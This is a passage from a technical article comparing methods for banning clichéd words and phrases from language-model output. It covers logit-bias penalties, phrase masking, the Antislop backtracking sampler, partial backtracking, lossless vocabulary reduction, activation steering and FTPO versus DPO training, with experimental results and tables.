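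Some users of such lists already know about this problem. Sukino publishes a list of a few hundred clichés for programs that can ban whole strings of text, and warns that it "will break the model" on software that can ban only individual tokens. One entry is "the weight of", which such software could block by banning "the".

### Using a weaker penalty

The simplest alternative is a soft ban, which lowers the scores of the listed words by a few points. Schmalbach tried this in July 2026 by having DeepSeek V4 Flash edit eight complete AI-written articles, with instructions to keep every fact, name and qualification. The model edited each article once with no bias and once with a bias of −8 on a list of words typical of AI prose.

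Schmalbach chose a bias of −8 after a trial at −100 removed every listed word but sent the model into a loop. At −8 the model produced usable articles, but most of the listed words remained. The originals contained 264 of them and the edited versions 180. Ordinary editing might account for some of this drop, since there is no published count for the versions edited without a bias.

A bias of −8 divides a token's odds by about 3,000, yet surprisingly, two thirds of the words remained. The task probably explains much of this. Without the bias, the edited articles shared 98% of their five-word sequences with the originals, so the model was mostly copying. If a model gives the original's next word a probability of 99.99%, a bias of −8 only lowers it to 77%, whereas a starting probability of 99.9% falls to 25%. Some words may also have remained in forms that the list didn't cover.

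Six of the eight biased versions kept the meaning and read at least as well as the original, compared with seven of the eight unbiased ones. With only eight articles, this difference could easily be chance. One failure changed a name or other entity and dropped the word "appears", which turned a cautious claim into a definite one. Another replaced "That detail matters because" with "That details why". In further tests, raising the penalty from 4 points to 12 didn't consistently remove more words.

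Schmalbach also tried putting a list of 93 words in the prompt, using GPT-5.6 Sol. Listed words appeared 11 times in five articles edited without the list and once in five edited with it. But two of the five articles edited with the list lost or changed information, while all five edited without it kept their meaning. The model and articles differed from those in the first test, so the results don't show which method is better.

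Penalizing thousands of tokens isn't always harmful if the penalties are small enough. Cohen and colleagues learned a set of biases that slightly improved math scores. The biases made 2,536 ordinary words, such as "while", "there" and "because", less likely, along with fragments such as "reet", from "street". Most of these reductions were tiny, so they wouldn't keep a cliché out of a story.

### Waiting for the whole phrase

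A program can ban a phrase without banning its first word by masking only the token that would complete the phrase. With "took a deep breath" on the list, the model can write "took" freely, and the program blocks "breath" only after "took a deep". *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) uses this method to stop small AI agents from repeating a tool call that has just failed. The profanity filter tested on GPT-2 works the same way.

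This needs no extra calls to the model, and it leaves other uses of each word alone. But the model has already written "took a deep" and has to finish the sentence another way, as with "mortg" in the earlier example.

The Antislop sampler of Paech and colleagues solves this by going back. It lets the model write normally and searches the text for banned words and phrases. When it finds one, it deletes the text from the start of that phrase, lowers the probability of the phrase's first token at that position, and draws again. It keeps the logits from earlier steps, so it doesn't need to recompute them for the new draw. The new probability, before rescaling, is

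p(new) = p(old) × 10^(−10s),

where *s* is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. After the reduction, the sampler applies min-p. If the model draws the same token again anyway, the sampler lets the phrase stand and ignores it from then on, which prevents an endless cycle of deletion and rewriting.

Paech and colleagues describe a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005, and writes "The art of Tapestry". They calculate the result for a strength of 0.2 with min-p at 0.1. The other rows of the table follow from the same formula, assuming every other token is too unlikely to pass min-p.

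| Strength *s* | "Tapestry" before rescaling | Chance of "Tapestry" after min-p | Chance of "Mural" after min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0099 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.00099 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 0.000099 | 17% | 83% |
| 1 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 0% | 100% |

At a strength of 0.2, "Mural" has only about 5% of the reduced probability of "Tapestry", so min-p removes "Mural" and the essay keeps its subject. At full strength, the model would have to write about the art of murals. In an ordinary story, where "tapestry" competes with several other good words, even a strength of 0.2 would usually remove it.

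The right suppression strength depends on how often a listed word or phrase is needed. Paech and colleagues tested this with prompts that required a listed phrase exactly three times in a story. A strength of 0.4 allowed the phrase in these stories and still removed 90% of listed phrases from ordinary writing.

The penalty is the same as a logit bias, except that the sampler applies it only where the model has just written the whole phrase, while a logit bias applies at every step. A strength of 0.35 has about the same effect as the bias of −8 that Schmalbach used, and full strength equals −23.

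In the experiment with long lists, the sampler removed every listed pattern, and the stories written with it scored slightly higher than the unrestricted ones. The sampler can also block patterns that no list of tokens could describe, such as sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y". To block these, a token ban would have to remove a word such as "not". Given search patterns for the construction, the sampler reduced its rate in one small Qwen model's writing to zero.

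The main drawback is speed. With 1,000 entries, the program's writing speed fell by 69%, and with 8,000 it fell by 96%, so the same text took about 25 times as long. The program may have to return to an earlier point hundreds of times in a single story. Paech and colleagues describe these figures as a worst case, since few people need such long lists. Their faster version writes text in chunks and checks each chunk only when it is complete, so it discards more text than necessary. But it needs only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so it can work through services that return those but don't support logit bias.

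### Choosing how far to go back

The Antislop sampler always returns to the start of the banned phrase, but the sentence may have gone wrong earlier. Approximately Aligned Decoding uses the model's probabilities to decide how far to go back. Melcer and colleagues tested this partial backtracking method on forbidden vowels and invented function names. It builds on a slower method, Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures (ASAp), which Park and colleagues introduced for output that must follow a grammar.

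In the version Melcer and colleagues describe, ASAp lets the model write until it breaks the rule. ASAp then records the failed text, subtracts that text's probability from every step that led to it, and starts again from the beginning. The model can't produce the same failure twice, and the relative probabilities of all other texts stay the same.

The earlier two-letter example, where the operator bans AA, shows how this works. The first time the model writes AA, ASAp subtracts AA's probability of 1/4 from the 1/2 that belonged to texts starting with A. That leaves 1/4 out of the remaining 3/4, so the model now starts with A a third of the time. After A, it must write B. Each of the three allowed texts now has a probability of 1/3, the same probability that conditioning gives.

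Approximately Aligned Decoding makes the same subtraction but can keep part of the failed text. Starting from the first token, it keeps each token with a chance equal to the token's new probability divided by its old one. When it first rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability has risen, and the model continues from there.

In the example, the probability of the first A has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3, so the method keeps it two times out of three and otherwise replaces it with B. If it keeps the first A, it must replace the second A with B. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

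| Text | Mask | Partial backtracking | ASAp |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 50.0% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| BA | 25.0% | 29.2% | 33.3% |
| BB | 25.0% | 29.2% | 33.3% |

Partial backtracking still favors AB, but only half as much as the mask does. In the earlier three-letter simulation with eight texts banned, its divergence from conditioning was 0.154, less than half the mask's.

For the first failure in a text, multiplying the chances of keeping each token gives a simple formula. The chance of keeping the text up to a given point is

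(1 − q) / (1 − q₀),

where *q* is the probability that the model would write the same banned ending again from that point, and *q*₀ is the probability that it would write the whole failed text again from the start. For a text of any length, *q*₀ is close to zero, so the chance is about 1 − *q*.

This explains why the method produces so few broken words. Suppose "age" has a probability of 99% after "mortg" and the rule forbids it. The method keeps "mortg" only about 1% of the time, so it nearly always goes back before the start of the word. If "age" had a probability of only 10%, the method would keep "mortg" 90% of the time and choose a different ending. It behaves like a mask when the model has good alternatives and goes back further when it doesn't.

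ASAp, the method that started again after each failure in the earlier tests, needed 321 model calls per token when vowels were forbidden, compared with 4.2 for partial backtracking. It needed so many because nearly every attempt contains a forbidden letter, and ASAp has to discover a huge number of failed texts one by one. The difference was much smaller when failures were rare. On the programming tasks where blocking changed the larger model's output, ASAp needed 1.56 calls per token and partial backtracking needed 1.08.

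Another problem with Park and colleagues' original version of ASAp is that its early outputs are still distorted, because it applies a mask while writing each attempt (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, 2025). *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start approaching the correct distribution. On one problem, 100 ASAp samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were further from that distribution than the output of an ordinary mask.

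Parys and colleagues propose an exact method that uses more information from each attempt. At every position the model reaches, their program records all the forbidden next tokens, including those the model didn't choose, and subtracts their probability from later attempts. The method worked well for structured text. On a set of database questions, it answered 57.8% correctly with 1.11 attempts per question, while a mask answered 52.5% correctly.

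A ban list for prose is much harder. Parys and colleagues write that their method works poorly when there are many unrelated ways to break the rule that don't share a beginning. Stories soon diverge, so what the program learns from one attempt rarely applies to the middle of the next. In the earlier example of a 200-token reply with a banned mass of 0.1 at every step, even if the program had learned every forbidden token that could occur in the first 20 steps, an attempt would get through the other 180 only about once in 170 million tries.

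### Removing tokens without removing words

*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove almost any set of tokens without harming the text. The model can still spell out a removed token using smaller tokens, and the method gives this spelling the original token's probability. If someone removed " tapestry", the model would write the word in pieces, as often as before.

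A worked example uses a model that writes only zeros and ones, with four tokens: 0, 1, 00 and 001. The first token is 0 with 10% probability, 1 with 10%, 00 with 50% and 001 with 30%. The example then removes 001.

An ordinary mask would divide the missing 30% among the other three tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The text 001 would then never appear, even though the model could write it as 00 followed by 1. In the training data, the tokenizer always turns those three digits into the single token 001, so the model has learned that the token 1 never follows the token 00.

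The lossless method instead adds the 30% to 00, the first piece of 001, so 00 now has a probability of 80%. It also changes the next step so that 1 follows 00 with a probability of 37.5%. Since 37.5% of 80% is 30%, the text 001 is exactly as likely as before. Chijiwa and colleagues prove that the probability of every text stays the same when the calculation is exact. In practice, they use a faster approximation that considers only the 300 most likely tokens at each step.

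The method was tested by removing all tokens longer than a set number of bytes. A four-byte limit leaves short tokens such as " egg" but removes most whole English words. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Full vocabulary | Up to 4 bytes, mask | Up to 4 bytes, lossless | Up to 8 bytes, mask | Up to 8 bytes, lossless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 30.4% | 7.3% | 31.4% | 30.6% | 31.8% |
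| Llama3.2-3B | 26.0% | 11.5% | 25.9% | 26.3% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.3% | 23.7% | 71.4% | 66.0% | 72.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 76.7% | 34.7% | 79.3% | 72.4% | 79.2% |

When tokens were limited to one or two bytes, every masked model scored zero, while the lossless method stayed close to normal accuracy. The shorter tokens could still spell every word in all of these tests. The masked models failed because they gave those spellings too little probability, so they wrote something else.

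The method can't be used to remove words from the text, because it is designed to preserve them. Chijiwa and colleagues developed it to let models with different vocabularies work together by reducing each vocabulary to the tokens they share.

### Steering the model away from an idea

Another approach changes the model's internal activity before it produces any logits. In its Taboo experiment, *Don't Say It!* uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. For each forbidden word, the method finds the feature that responds to it most strongly. It then pushes Gemma-3-4B's activity away from those features while the model writes. The prompt doesn't mention the forbidden words.

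This was a weak ban. Only 55.7% of the descriptions obeyed the rules, which is better than with no restriction but far worse than with a prompt or a mask. The ban also made the model drift out of Italian, usually into English, French or Spanish, in about 45% of the descriptions people read, compared with 6% when a program blocked the words during decoding.

The eight participants identified the secret word from 38% of the descriptions written with words blocked during decoding, 31% of the steered descriptions, and 23% of those where the prompt had listed the forbidden words. Blocking had shown a similar advantage over prompting when models did the guessing. But a blocked description could still be fluent and completely wrong. One described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, such as a tear.

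### Training the model to avoid the list

The slow Antislop sampler can also produce training data for a model that avoids the listed phrases without the sampler. Each time the sampler backtracks from a banned phrase, it records the text before the phrase, the token that began it and several good alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

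Paech and colleagues compared two ways to train on these examples. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method, trains a model to prefer one response over another. Here each response was a single token. Their own method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), promotes several alternatives at once and is designed to leave the rest of the model's vocabulary unaffected.

FTPO measures the gap Δ between the logit of an alternative and that of the rejected token. Training tries to raise this gap to a chosen margin *m* by reducing

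log(1 + e^(m − Δ)).

The method gives this term less weight as the gap approaches the margin, and none once the alternative leads by *m*. With the default margin of 2, the term stops affecting training once an alternative is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token. Two further penalties keep the logits near their original values. The first is fairly weak and applies to the alternatives and the rejected token, while the second is much stronger and applies to all other tokens.

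The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B. Suppression is how much less often the listed patterns appeared. Lexical diversity is relative to the original model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long stories, which ran to about 30,000 tokens.

| Training | List length | Suppression | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% |
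| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 87.6% |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 88.0% |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 88.9% |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 84.7% |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 86.1% |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 86.4% |

FTPO removed most of the listed patterns with little change in writing quality, but with the 2,000-entry list, the model's MMLU score fell from 59.0% to 55.9%. DPO did more damage on every measure, especially in long stories, where the score fell by almost half with the longest list. Even so, the DPO model's stories were far better than those written under the token ban.

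The comparison depends partly on a DPO setting that limits how far the model can move from its original behavior. In a separate test with a list of 1,000 entries, DPO at its strictest setting reduced writing quality by less than 1% but achieved only 74.7% suppression. FTPO reached 94.4% on the same list with a similarly small loss in quality.

FTPO can also ruin a model without its safeguards. When Paech and colleagues effectively disabled the cutoff at the margin, suppression rose to 98%, but writing quality fell to 19.6, below the token ban's 28, and the model began repeating single words. Without the penalty on the alternatives and the rejected token, quality fell to 39.7. A much stronger version of that penalty kept quality at 69.7 but reduced suppression to 56%.

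Training takes more work at the start, because the operator needs the model's weights and has to generate examples with the slow sampler, but afterwards the model writes at its normal speed. With lists of 1,000 entries, FTPO suppressed 89% of the listed patterns in Mistral-Small but only 66% in Llama-3.3-70B. The Llama model was more prone to repetition after this kind of training, so Paech and colleagues changed only its final layer, which turns the model's internal activity into logits.
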